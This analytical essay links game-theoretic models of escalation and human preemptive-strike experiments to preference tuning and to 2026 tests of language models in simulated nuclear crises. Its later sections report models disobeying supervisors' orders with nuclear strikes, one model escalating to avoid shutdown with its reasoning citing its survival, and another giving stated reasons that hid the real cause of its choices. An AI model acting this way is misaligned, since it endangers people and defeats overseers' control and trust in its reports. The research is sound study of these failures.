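Two parties in their model escalate a confrontation until one concedes or a disaster ends it. Neither can control or foresee exactly when the disaster will happen. The party that concedes gets 1, and the winner gets 1 plus its benefit from prevailing. If disaster comes first, both get 0. Each party knows only its estimate of its own benefit and decides in advance how far to escalate. The probability of peace is the chance that one party concedes before the disaster.

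A party that stays in slightly longer gains its benefit if the other concedes in that time, but it risks losing the payoff of 1 it could have had by conceding. In equilibrium, the expected gain and loss balance. If each party knows its own benefit exactly and benefits are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a party with a benefit of 0.1 concedes when the accumulated risk of disaster reaches about 0.5 percent. A party with a benefit of 0.5 concedes at 18 percent, and one with a benefit of 0.9 at 75 percent.

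Better knowledge makes some parties concede sooner and others hold out longer. Since the confrontation ends as soon as either one concedes, the earlier concessions have the larger effect. Sorokin and Winter prove that if both parties' estimates become more accurate and the average stays the same, peace becomes more likely and each party is better off on average. They give these figures for benefits spread evenly from 0 to a maximum:

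| Maximum benefit | Probability of peace if neither knows its benefit | If each knows its own benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.873 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.792 |
| 10 | 0.286 | 0.533 |

On average, each party is willing to accept the same disaster risk as before, measured as accumulated hazard, so the parties don't become more cautious. Neither party learns anything about the other, because the benefits are independent.

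Larger benefits from winning make peace less likely. In one example, raising the average benefit from 1/2 to 2/3 lowers the probability of peace from 0.873 to 0.806 and leaves both parties worse off on average.

Pessimism about one's own gains from winning should therefore make peace more likely. When neither party knows its benefit, the probability of peace is 2/(2 + average benefit). If the maximum benefit is 10, the average is 5 and the probability is 0.286. If both parties halved their estimates of the benefit, and each knew that the other had, the probability would rise to 0.444. But if they instead halved their estimates of what they would get by conceding, it would fall to 0.154. To favor peace, pessimism has to lower the estimated value of winning, just as it has to lower the estimated value of striking in the first-strike game.

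Pessimism can also make better knowledge harmful. Suppose parties deliberately underestimate the value of winning until they learn it. If that value averages 5 and is at most 10, informed parties reach peace with probability 0.533. Uninformed parties are more likely to reach peace if they assume a value below about 1.75. Learning the true value would then raise the risk of disaster, because the parties' underestimate would no longer restrain them.

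The theorem also requires that the parties start out alike and that their benefits are unrelated, so it doesn't cover uncertainty about the value of something they both want, such as the oil under a disputed seabed. The game can have several equilibria, and Sorokin and Winter pick one by assuming that each party has a tiny chance of never conceding.

If only one party learns more, a small improvement in its information still helps when the two started out alike, but only half as much as when both learn. One party learning more can do harm if they started out different. In one example, the maximum benefit is 1, and one party knows its benefit exactly while the other knows little more than the average. The poorly informed party concedes to most opponents almost at once, so peace is nearly certain. If it also learned its benefit exactly, the probability of peace would drop to 0.873.

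## Experiments with people in first-strike games and war games

People in experiments often attack out of fear even when nobody can gain by attacking. In war games, players who attack without provocation tend to overrate themselves. The models in the last section mostly treat fear of the other side and optimism about winning separately, but one person can easily have both.

### The preemptive strike game

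*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced a game in which two strangers start with 1,500 yen each and can press a button within 60 seconds. If neither presses, both keep all their money. Otherwise, the first to press pays 100 yen, and the other loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press. The attacker gets none of the 1,000 yen, so both players do best if nobody presses.

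Someone might still press out of spite, to end up with 1,400 yen against the other's 500, or out of fear that the other will press first. To separate these motives, Simunovic and colleagues ran a version in which only one player had a working button. That player had no reason to fear the other but could still press out of spite. Only 1 of 26 did press, compared with about half when both buttons worked.

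This is strong evidence of fear, but it doesn't show that the players were too pessimistic. Let c be the cost of pressing, L the victim's loss and p the chance that the other player presses. If two players who both press are equally likely to be first, pressing has the higher average payoff when

p > 2c / (c + L)

With these payoffs the limit is about 18 percent, close to the 1/6 in the first-strike game. Since half of the players pressed, pressing earned 1,175 yen on average and waiting earned 1,000. In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on the game's design, Simunovic argues that players had no good reason to expect the other to want to attack. Simunovic may be right about what players wanted, but many attacked anyway, so those who trusted the other player earned less on average.

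*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a lower-stakes version in which the fear looks more excessive. Each of 176 students at Hokkaido University started with 1,000 yen, and a victim lost 500. At these stakes the limit on p is 33 percent, but only 19 percent of the students pressed. Waiting earned about 904 yen on average and pressing about 861. A student who pressed to protect their money either overestimated the danger or accepted lower average earnings to make a large loss less likely. Thirty percent of men pressed, compared with 5 percent of women.

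Both studies also divided players into arbitrary groups, in the 2017 study by their taste in paintings. Whether the other player belonged to the same group made no clear difference to how often players attacked. In the 2013 study, 32 percent attacked a member of the other group and 29 percent attacked a member of their own. In the 2017 study, both figures were 19.3 percent.

Unprovoked attacks aren't always as rare as 1 in 26. *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* (Liu, Song and Li, 2022) repeated the comparison with 140 university students in China. 57 percent attacked when both players could, and 32 percent attacked when only they could. The instructions described the button as a way to stop the other player from causing a loss, so some students may have pressed it for protection they didn't need.

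The students then chose again with a blue button added. Pressing it cost each player 10 coins and ruled out any further attack. The red button still cost the victim 100 coins.

| | Red | Blue | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both players can attack** | 13% | 46% | 41% |
| **Only one can attack** | 17% | 11% | 72% |

The threat made people much more likely to choose the blue button and no more likely to choose the red one. Most of those who had attacked under threat apparently wanted safety and didn't mind giving up the chance to do serious harm.

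Liu and colleagues also asked about emotions. Students who faced a possible attack reported more fear, but also more hope that the other player would hold back. Fear was associated with more attacks, while hope seemed to reduce them in one analysis but had no statistically significant effect in a simpler one. These results fit Eichberger and colleagues' model, in which optimism and pessimism are separate traits and a player can have some of each. But the students answered after choosing whether to attack, so some may have reported fear to explain their choice.

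### Rivalry between countries

Countries, unlike arbitrary groups, have a history with one another. In *War or Peace?*, Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017) had 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students play the game against one stranger from each country, knowing only the stranger's nationality. The stakes were harsher than before, because a player who was attacked lost everything. An American student, for example, got 14 dollars if nobody attacked, 12 for attacking first and nothing if the other player attacked first.

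Chinese students attacked Japanese players 20 percentage points more often than they attacked other Chinese players, and they attacked Americans 12 points more often. Japanese students attacked Chinese players 25 points more often than they attacked other Japanese players, and they attacked Americans 11 points more often. American students attacked all three nationalities about equally often.

A week before the game, the students had rated relations between the countries on seven-point scales. Among Japanese students, each extra point of perceived competition was associated with 40 percent higher odds of attacking a foreigner. Among Chinese students, the perceived likelihood of a future military conflict mattered more, with each point associated with 23 percent higher odds. Among American students, each point of optimism about future relations was associated with 34 percent lower odds.

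Jing and colleagues also asked the students what share of each nationality they expected to attack them. The last column below gives the earlier formula's result for each country's payoffs.

| | Expected from Americans | Expected from Chinese | Expected from Japanese | Attacking pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **American students** | 51% | 52% | 51% | 25% |
| **Chinese students** | 46% | 34% | 45% | 20% |
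| **Japanese students** | 57% | 62% | 56% | 18% |

Every average is above the limit, even for compatriots. In all three countries, students who expected more attacks were also more likely to attack foreigners. The odds of attacking rose by roughly 4 to 6 percent with each additional percentage point of expected attacks. As in the Chinese study of emotions, students were asked about their expectations after they had decided whether to attack.

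Students who had attacked could then switch to a blue button that cost both sides the same small amount. More than half did so in every pairing of nationalities. However, 15 percent of all Chinese students kept the harmful attack when facing a Japanese player, as did 24 percent of all Japanese students when facing a Chinese player. So fear accounts for most of the attacks, but probably not all.

To test whether perceptions of a rivalry cause attacks, Jing and colleagues randomly assigned 127 American adults to see one of two real CNN interviews. One presented economic interdependence between the United States and China as mostly beneficial, and the other as mostly harmful. After the negative interview, participants attacked Chinese players 13 percentage points more often than Japanese players. After the positive interview, the gap was 3 points, small enough to be chance. Participants expected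 59 percent of Chinese players to attack after the negative interview and 51 percent after the positive one.

This result is suggestive at best. The difference between the two gaps narrowly missed statistical significance, and the group that saw the positive interview had already attacked less in a practice round. The interviews may also have affected behavior through something other than fear, since anger about China's rise explained part of the effect, while trust in the Chinese people or their government did not.

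### Many rounds and growing arsenals

The preemptive strike game is over within a minute. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) studied a longer first-strike game, in which two players accumulate earnings over many rounds and either can "deactivate" the other at any point. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can't strike back.

Striking brings no material gain, so if both players care only about money and know this about each other, neither should ever strike. Yet Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) report in *Arms Races and Conflict* that fear led up to 80 percent of participants to strike. Abbink and de Haan found no pure nastiness among their players but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust made attacks considerably rarer.

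Abbink, Dong and Huang added weapons to the game. In each of 12 rounds, a player could buy one "rocket" for 1 Australian dollar, and a strike cost 1.50. A strike ruined only the opponent if the striker had more rockets, both players if they had the same number, and only the striker if the striker had fewer. Theory again predicts no strikes, and it also predicts that players buy no rockets.

| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck |
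|---|---|
| Players see each other's arsenals | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Arsenals are hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| The same head start, but the players can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

The version with hidden arsenals comes closest to testing doubt about one's own gains alongside fear of the other side. Players who couldn't see the opponent's arsenal spent about as much on rockets as those who could ($7.60 against $7.22), so they presumably still felt threatened. But they didn't know whether a strike would succeed. In 16 pairs, one player had more rockets at some point without knowing it, and nobody struck. When arsenals were visible, 17 pairs became unequal and someone struck in 13 of them.

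Doubt that a strike would succeed therefore seems to have made people less likely to attack. But they may also have been less afraid of being attacked, since each player could reason that the other had the same doubt. The experiment can't fully separate these two effects.

Trade worked differently, by making peace worth more than in the version without it. In every round before a strike, the two players could bargain over how to split 7 dollars. If they agreed, they received their shares instead of their usual earnings for the round, which totaled at most 6.80 dollars for the two. A strike ended the bargaining for good. In the first-strike game, increasing the payoff for mutual waiting from 10 to 14 would have a similar effect, raising the highest p at which a player waits from 1/6 to 3/8.

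### Confidence in war games and imagined crises

Johnson, McDermott and colleagues ran a war game in 2006 in which players from the Cambridge, Massachusetts, area each led a fictional country in a dispute. Before the game, they ranked themselves against the other players. In each of six rounds, they divided their country's wealth among the military, infrastructure and cash reserves, and chose whether to negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. They expected a bonus for winning, and more than one strategy could win.

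Kahneman and Renshon (2009) report in *Hawkish Biases* that the players were generally too optimistic and that those who made unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be overconfident. The link between overconfidence and unprovoked attacks was statistically significant only for men.

The players weren't assigned their level of confidence, so a competitive temperament could have produced both the high self-rankings and the attacks. A self-ranking also differs from an action value, which is the payoff a player expects from a particular action. Someone who expects to be the best player may also expect to be the best negotiator, so confidence favors attack only if it raises the expected payoff from fighting more than it raises the expected payoff from negotiating.

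The same team pointed out another limitation, that players in a competitive game may simply be trying to win. Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) followed up in *Dead Certain* by asking 130 men how they would respond as US president to three invented crises: a hijacked airliner, a resurgent Taliban in Afghanistan and a possible coup against a socialist leader in Latin America. For each crisis, the men chose some form of concession, negotiation or military attack and rated its likelihood of success from 0 to 10.

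Men who were more confident chose more aggressive policies, as did men who were more conservative. But because the crises were hypothetical, nobody could tell whether the men were *over*confident. Participants also rated only the option they picked, although the choice depends on the difference between the options' ratings. Someone who rated an attack 9 out of 10 might have rated negotiation 8 or 2.

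### Two biases that favor hawks

Kahneman and Renshon argue that almost all the biases psychologists have recently identified make people more hawkish in conflicts than an objective observer would be. Two of the main biases correspond to the two attitudes in the first-strike game.

The first is overconfidence. In one survey they cite, people starting small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80 percent or more, when the true figure was about a third. Wars usually start when each side thinks it is likely to win, or at least when the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent, so more realistic estimates would mean fewer wars.

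The second is the fundamental attribution error, a tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character and overlook their circumstances. In one experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers thought of him. They mostly assumed the essays reflected the writers' own views, even after learning that the writers had been assigned a side. In a conflict, a government that makes this error will see a frightened rival's preparations as proof of hostility.

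Friendly behavior by a rival may not reduce suspicion. In interviews, political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria attributed their adversaries' hostile acts to character but their friendly acts to circumstances. Thinking harder about a rival's motives may not reduce suspicion either. In a computer game, participants who spent several minutes imagining the other players' motives and strategies were more likely to be suspicious of them and more certain that they were right.

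Overconfidence about fighting is the opposite of pessimism about one's own gains, while the attribution error makes people more pessimistic about their opponents. People therefore tend to be optimistic about themselves and pessimistic about others at the same time. For example, a player in the first-strike game might put the chance of an attack at 0.2 when it is really 0.1, and also overestimate the payoff from striking by 1 point.

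| | Believes p is 0.1 | Believes p is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Values Strike correctly** | Wait 8, Strike 7.2: waits | Wait 6, Strike 6.4: strikes |
| **Values Strike 1 point too high** | Wait 8, Strike 8.2: strikes | Wait 6, Strike 7.4: strikes |

Correcting only one of the errors doesn't prevent an attack here, because either is enough to cause one. A general who learns to be more realistic about winning still has an exaggerated fear of the enemy, while reassurance about the enemy doesn't correct a general's exaggerated hopes of winning. With smaller errors, correcting one might be enough. For example, a player who believes p is 0.12 when it is really 0.05, and overestimates the payoff from Strike by the same 1 point, attacks with both errors but waits with only one of them.

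Kahneman and Renshon first made their case in a 2007 magazine article, which caused some controversy. One objection is that some biases favor doves. They concede that leaders can be too optimistic about negotiating a settlement, and that more European politicians in the 1930s should have attributed Hitler's behavior to his character. Overestimating the payoff from waiting is the same kind of mistake as overestimating the payoff from striking, but it makes a strike less likely.

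The attribution error doesn't always help hawks, because exaggerated fear makes a player more peaceful in some games, such as chicken. Kahneman and Renshon also rely mainly on experiments that weren't about conflict. Some of the biases vary between cultures, and one study found much less unrealistic optimism among Japanese participants than among Canadians.

A government that decides collectively might still be too quick to attack. Jing and colleagues cite a review of many experiments in which groups behaved more competitively than individuals.

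### States that are unsure of victory

Governments may become more careful when they can't tell who would win a war. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub tested this in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* (2016, summarized in Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?*). Earlier research had mostly found that two evenly matched states, whose war would be hard to predict, were more likely to fight. Bas and Schub argue that this overlooks third parties. If power is spread evenly among many states, any of several outsiders could join a war and change its outcome, so a state considering war has reason to hold back.

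The study measured uncertainty from the distribution of power among the relevant states, giving more weight to the powerful ones, and compared it with records of militarized disputes. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of uncertainty lowered the probability of conflict from 15.6 to 9.7 percent, with other factors held constant. In a separate analysis of new conflicts per year, the expected number fell from around 11 to less than 1. The two analyses agree on the direction of the effect but suggest very different sizes, so the second result should be treated with some caution. Most regional results were in the same direction, though some were not statistically significant.

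These results resemble what happened when Abbink and colleagues hid the arsenals, and they fit Dam's argument that unobserved agents can weaken the case for a strike. Sorokin and Winter studied a different kind of uncertainty, which may explain why their finding that better knowledge makes peace more likely seems to conflict with these results. The parties in their model don't know how much they would value winning, while the states in Bas and Schub's data don't know who else would fight.

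The data also cover the distribution of power but not leaders' beliefs. A leader who held back might have been pessimistic, disliked risk, or judged correctly that outsiders would make the war harder to win.

### From people to trained agents

People in these experiments are usually pessimistic about others' intentions but not about their own actions, whereas an agent trained with conservative Q-learning is pessimistic only about its own actions. Evidence that people attack out of fear therefore doesn't imply that such an agent will.

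Human fear can still affect what the agent learns through its data. In a record of the 2013 game, with half of the players pressing, the average payoffs would be 1,000 yen for waiting and 1,175 yen for pressing. Because the two actions are equally common, the penalty would affect both equally, and an agent trained on this record would learn to attack. An agent trained on a record of the 2017 game would learn to wait, because waiting paid more and the penalty would further discourage pressing, the rarer action.

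The version of the game in which only one side can attack would also be a useful test for a trained agent. If an agent attacks only because it expects an attack, it should stop once it knows that the other side can't attack. An agent that learned from a violent record through conservative Q-learning might keep attacking, because its reluctance to wait doesn't depend on what it expects from the opponent.

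The blue button would be less informative. In Liu and colleagues' version, the attacker loses 10 coins by pressing either button first, and the buttons differ only in how much the other player loses. People who choose blue show some concern for the other player, but an agent that maximizes only its own reward has no reason to prefer either button, however fearful or peaceful it is.

*Fortune Favours the Bold* uses a simulation of warring states to argue that overconfidence can be an advantage. Johnson and colleagues describe another model in which overconfident strategies could evolve in competition with accurate ones under a wide range of conditions, and they suggest that overconfidence may once have helped people bluff opponents and recruit allies. For similar reasons, developers who repeatedly keep the agents that win simulated wars might make them overconfident, and so more like people,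 without intending to.

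## Language models tuned on fixed data and tested in simulated crises

Developers often tune language models on a fixed record of human judgments while keeping the tuned model close to an earlier version. This works much like pessimism about one's own gains, and it includes no worst-case assumption about an opponent. Yet tuned models often escalate in simulated crises, and their written reasons include both the chance of winning and the danger of being attacked.

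### Preference tuning as offline learning

A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to what might come next. After training it on a large body of text, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second program, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences by scoring answers. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

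If nobody collects new comparisons during tuning, this is a form of offline learning, so nothing corrects an overestimated reward for an unusual answer. To limit the damage, both methods aim to maximize

average estimated reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model)

The reference model is usually the language model as it was before this stage, and β sets how much it costs to move away from it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the solution:

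probability of an answer = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The rule has the same form as the one in implicit Q-learning, with the reference model in place of the recorded behavior.

Suppose a model is used for advice in the first-strike game and can output only "Wait" or "Strike". The reference model outputs Strike 10 percent of the time, and the estimated reward for Strike is 1 point higher than for Wait. With β = 0.5, Wait has a weight of 0.9 and Strike a weight of 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the tuned model outputs Strike 45 percent of the time. It outputs Strike only 15 percent of the time with β = 2, and almost always with β = 0.1.

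At β = 0.5, the penalty has the same effect as ignoring the reference model and subtracting 1.15 points from the reward for Strike and 0.05 from the reward for Wait. As in conservative Q-learning, the rarer action loses more. If the reference model instead outputs Strike 90 percent of the time, Wait loses more. The tuned model then still outputs Strike 55 percent of the time, even if the reward for Wait is 1 point higher.

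Nothing in this objective represents another agent's choice. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that only the tuned model's probabilities change during optimization, while the reward model and the reference model stay fixed. The people who compared the answers may have considered how an enemy would respond, and the rewards would then reflect that, but the method never searches for the enemy response that would hurt the agent most.

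Worst-case thinking can still enter through the reference model, which has learned from what people write about war. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) quote Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie's view that this writing is heavily skewed toward coercion and deterrence theory. If that is right, a larger β would preserve more of that thinking.

### A stronger penalty for rare answers

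"Direct Preference Optimization" left open how its method would behave when a model exploits errors in the estimated rewards. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. Their algorithm changes one line of DPO to add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which is proportional to

sum over all answers of (tuned probability − reference probability)² / reference probability

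The same expression gives the shortfall in conservative Q-learning's lower bound for a single decision. It grows much faster than the KL divergence when a model moves toward rare answers. Suppose the tuned model always gives one particular answer:

| How often the reference model gives that answer | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 999 |

If the reward for the rarer answer is 10 points too high and all other answers are equally good, a KL penalty with β = 1 lets the tuned model give that answer 96 percent of the time. With a chi-squared penalty of the same nominal strength, the model gives it about 0.6 percent of the time.

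Huang and colleagues describe the chi-squared penalty as pessimism in the face of uncertainty, and they prove the same kind of coverage guarantee that pessimistic methods have in offline reinforcement learning. The penalty lowers the reward for answers the reference model rarely gives. It doesn't target aggressive answers or change any estimate of what an opponent will do. If the reference model rarely recommends restraint, the chi-squared penalty would make restraint harder to learn than the KL penalty does.

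### How often models escalate

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, was an early test in which five models, including GPT-4, each made decisions for an invented country. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, but peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. Some of the models' written justifications appealed to deterrence and to striking first. The 2026 paper also describes a follow-up by Xu and colleagues with 12 later models, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

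In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Each option had a value from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

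In 95 percent of the games, at least one player chose an option at or above limited nuclear use, which has a value of 450. This range includes two threats of strategic attack, at 850 and 950, so the figure covers threats as well as strikes. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight concession options.

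*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, found far less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Half of the 151 scenarios were about escalation and offered five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8 percent of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23 percent. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 2 percent of its answers.

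The two sets of results are hard to compare. Payne counts a game if the choice occurs even once in its 20 turns, whereas Jensen and colleagues count single answers. Payne's models also faced an opponent who could exploit restraint, and they could win only by gaining territory.

### What the models expected from their opponents

Payne's models had to predict the opponent's next action before choosing their own, which makes it possible to check for pessimism about opponents without relying on the models' explanations. In the last row below, a positive number means opponents were on average more aggressive than the model had predicted.

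| | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with a choice at 450 or above | 64% | 86% | 79% |
| Games with a choice at 850 or above | 36% | 64% | 29% |
| Actual minus predicted action, on average | +43 | −6 | −55 |

Gemini forecast more aggression than it met, as an opponent pessimist would. GPT-5.2 forecast too little, and it was the least likely of the three to reach 450. But Claude's forecasts had almost no bias, and it reached both levels most often. So overestimating the opponent's aggression can't explain all of the escalation, though a comparison of three models is weak evidence.

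On average, Gemini overestimated how far its opponents would escalate, but in two games it predicted restraint from GPT-5.2 just before GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war. In one of those games, it dismissed the warnings as a bluff.

Payne's rules reward escalation even when a model expects a mild move from its opponent, because territory is zero-sum and the side that escalates further gains it. Some of Claude's reasoning is clearly about gaining this advantage. In one game, it wrote that its larger arsenal "gives me escalation dominance if this continues".

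In a scenario about preemption, each side read in its prompt that its opponent was preparing a nuclear attack and that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Gemini chose strategic nuclear war by the fourth turn, writing that "the window for preemptive action is closing". Because this nearly repeats the prompt, it is better evidence that Gemini acted on a warning than that it tends to expect the worst. Claude received the same warning in another game, noted that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate, and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. It later escalated and won.

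### When restraint looks worthless

Neither high hopes nor fear of attack explains GPT-5.2's behavior in Payne's games very well. Without a deadline, it reached 450 in only 17 percent of games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached 450 in every game and won 75 percent of them. Near the end of one game, when it was behind on territory and the leader would win everything, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

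That is a low estimate of what restraint will earn, but it was accurate under the rules. In the first-strike game, if a deadline or a threatened loss of prestige lowered the value of mutual waiting from 10 to 7, Strike would be better at every p, so a player would attack even if it neither feared the opponent nor overrated its own attack. But Payne's deadline games also had stories that were more alarming than those in the other games, including the one about preemption, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the change.

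In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) had Grok, Claude, GPT, Mistral and Kimi each play an AI managing a crisis for a government after a minor naval incident. They could de-escalate or accept a 10 percent risk of war, and all five always de-escalated. Fitoussi then changed the value of restraint by adding a single sentence saying that parliament would shut the AI down if it de-escalated again. The adversary was no more threatening than before, but Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, while the other models almost never did. In 93 percent of the runs, Grok's internal reasoning mentioned its own survival.

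### Attacks on opponents who cannot strike

The experiments with people used a version of the game in which only one side could attack, and in the first experiment almost nobody did. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave language models a similar advantage. Nine models advised a country in the last round of a contest over a resource, choosing a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times.

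In English runs where their side already held 55 percent of the resource and was certain to win, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 still launched every time. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 percent of these runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. When Sonnet launched, its reasoning was that a launch "eliminates all uncertainty and secures victory with zero risk".

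Fear of a first strike can't explain these launches. But they don't show a preference for cruelty either, because the prompt said that the models' leaders expected them to win and mentioned no downside to launching. In the one-sided game, people lost money when they pressed the button. A test closer to that game would make the attacker lose something by launching unprovoked.

Fitoussi also compared a calm standoff with one in which the adversary had escalated every round and announced a strike. The payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma, and Mistral destroyed its opponent even in the calm version. Such payoffs give a model the same reason to attack even if it ignores the threat, so an attack under threat is little evidence of fear.

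### Maximin reasoning in a repeated game

The experiment in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) is the closest to the games in earlier sections. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model played 320 games, each model against copies of itself. In each round, the players chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The models were given only the ranking of the outcomes, from best to worst: attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while peaceful.

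| Version | Games with an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players | 81% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages | 43% |

GPT-5 wrote that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff" and was therefore the "maximin" choice, which is close to a textbook statement of the pessimist's argument. Other models wrote that peace was worth testing because the game might last. Sonnet never attacked in the basic version but attacked in every game with a stated length of ten rounds.

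Chupilkin sorted the written reasons by recurring phrases. In the basic version, 27.9 percent were precautionary or preemptive and 50.8 percent were about cooperating for an unknown length of time. These shares don't measure how many attacks came from fear. A peaceful game produced 20 reasons and a game with an attack in the first round produced two, so peaceful games weigh more heavily in the shares. The reported results imply 666 reasons in total, about 186 of them precautionary, but only 79 decisions to attack, so at least 107 of the precautionary reasons must have accompanied a decision to wait.

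A single round is again a prisoner's dilemma, so a model that writes about avoiding the worst outcome might have attacked even if it fully trusted the other player. The first-strike game would better separate attacks made out of fear from attacks made out of greed.

In the version with messages, a player could read the other's messages only from the second round on, but 33 of the 34 attacks came in the first round. Most of the difference from the basic version therefore arose before anyone had received a message. The models may have expected talk to help later, or merely mentioning communication in the prompt may have made them more cooperative.

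### Written reasons and their limits

In Fitoussi's clearest result, a model's written reasons left out a factor that changed its decision. An enemy was about to kill 1,000 civilians, and the only way to stop it was a strike that would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the strike would kill Chinese civilians and in none of 32 when it would kill Americans. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States against China, and never when playing China against the United States. It justified the strikes as proportionate and cited the laws of war when it refused, and it never gave nationality as a reason.

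The effect was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Claude Opus 5.5, but one clear case is enough to show that a sensible explanation may not identify the cause of a choice. So a model that writes that it fears an attack might make the same choice if the danger were removed. The only way to identify the cause is to change the supposed cause and see whether the decision changes.

Payne had the models write their assessment and forecast before they chose, and fed that text into the decision, to tie their reasons more closely to their actions. The text therefore can't be an explanation invented after the choice, but it may still have little influence on the choice. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly described its worsening position accurately and then did little to improve it.

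In Touchent's English runs with victory certain, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral words and 11 of the 17 where it didn't. The reasoning may have influenced the decision, or the reverse, because the model produced both together. A separate test, which varied the language of the reasoning, gives stronger evidence that the way a model reasons can affect what it does, even if its stated reasons are incomplete. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English, 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese, and 40 percent when given no instruction about reasoning. The 93 percent figure therefore depended on the instruction to reason in English.

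Other details of the prompt also affected the answers. Jensen and colleagues found that the eight models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate for three models by 4 to 8 percentage points. Because the sentences appeared together, the increase could come from the greater danger described or from the suggestion of a strike. Answers also often changed when the same question was repeated, and all five repetitions agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Scale AI cautions in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), its announcement of the benchmark, that it can't determine why the models differ.

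League and Dawson found that models playing two nuclear-armed countries avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. The models began using nuclear weapons when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives may cause escalation more than any disposition of the model does. They ran each version only a few times, and the models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered.

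Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that when language models both choose actions in a simulation and decide what happens next, the second role can produce escalation by itself. Payne's fixed rules avoid this problem. Matlin considers open-ended war games useful as stress tests that expose failures, but not as proof that a system is safe to use. The same seems true of the 2026 experiments, which show that particular models will recommend nuclear attacks under particular prompts but don't measure how often language models in general would start wars.

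### The missing experiment on training

These studies compare finished models from different companies, and the models differ in their data, size and much else. None of the studies varied pessimism in training and then measured escalation.

Payne suspects that RLHF explains GPT-5.2's restraint, because raters tend to reward harmless answers, but notes that outsiders can't verify this. Even if tuning is responsible, the rewards rather than the penalty might be the cause. With β = 0.5, a model that recommends a strike 1 percent of the time could have come from a reference model that did so 10 percent of the time, with a reward 1.2 points lower for recommending a strike than for not recommending one. A model that behaves identically could have come from a reference model that already recommended a strike 1 percent of the time, with equal rewards for both answers.

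A direct test would tune several copies of one model on the same comparisons, changing only β or the type of penalty. Each copy would then play two games, one in which both sides can attack and one in which only one side can, and forecast the opponent's action each time. According to the solution given earlier, the effect of raising β should depend on the reference model. Raising β from 0.5 to 2 cuts strikes from 45 to 15 percent in the example where the reference model chooses Strike 10 percent of the time, but raises them from 55 to 85 percent in the example where it chooses Strike 90 percent of the time.
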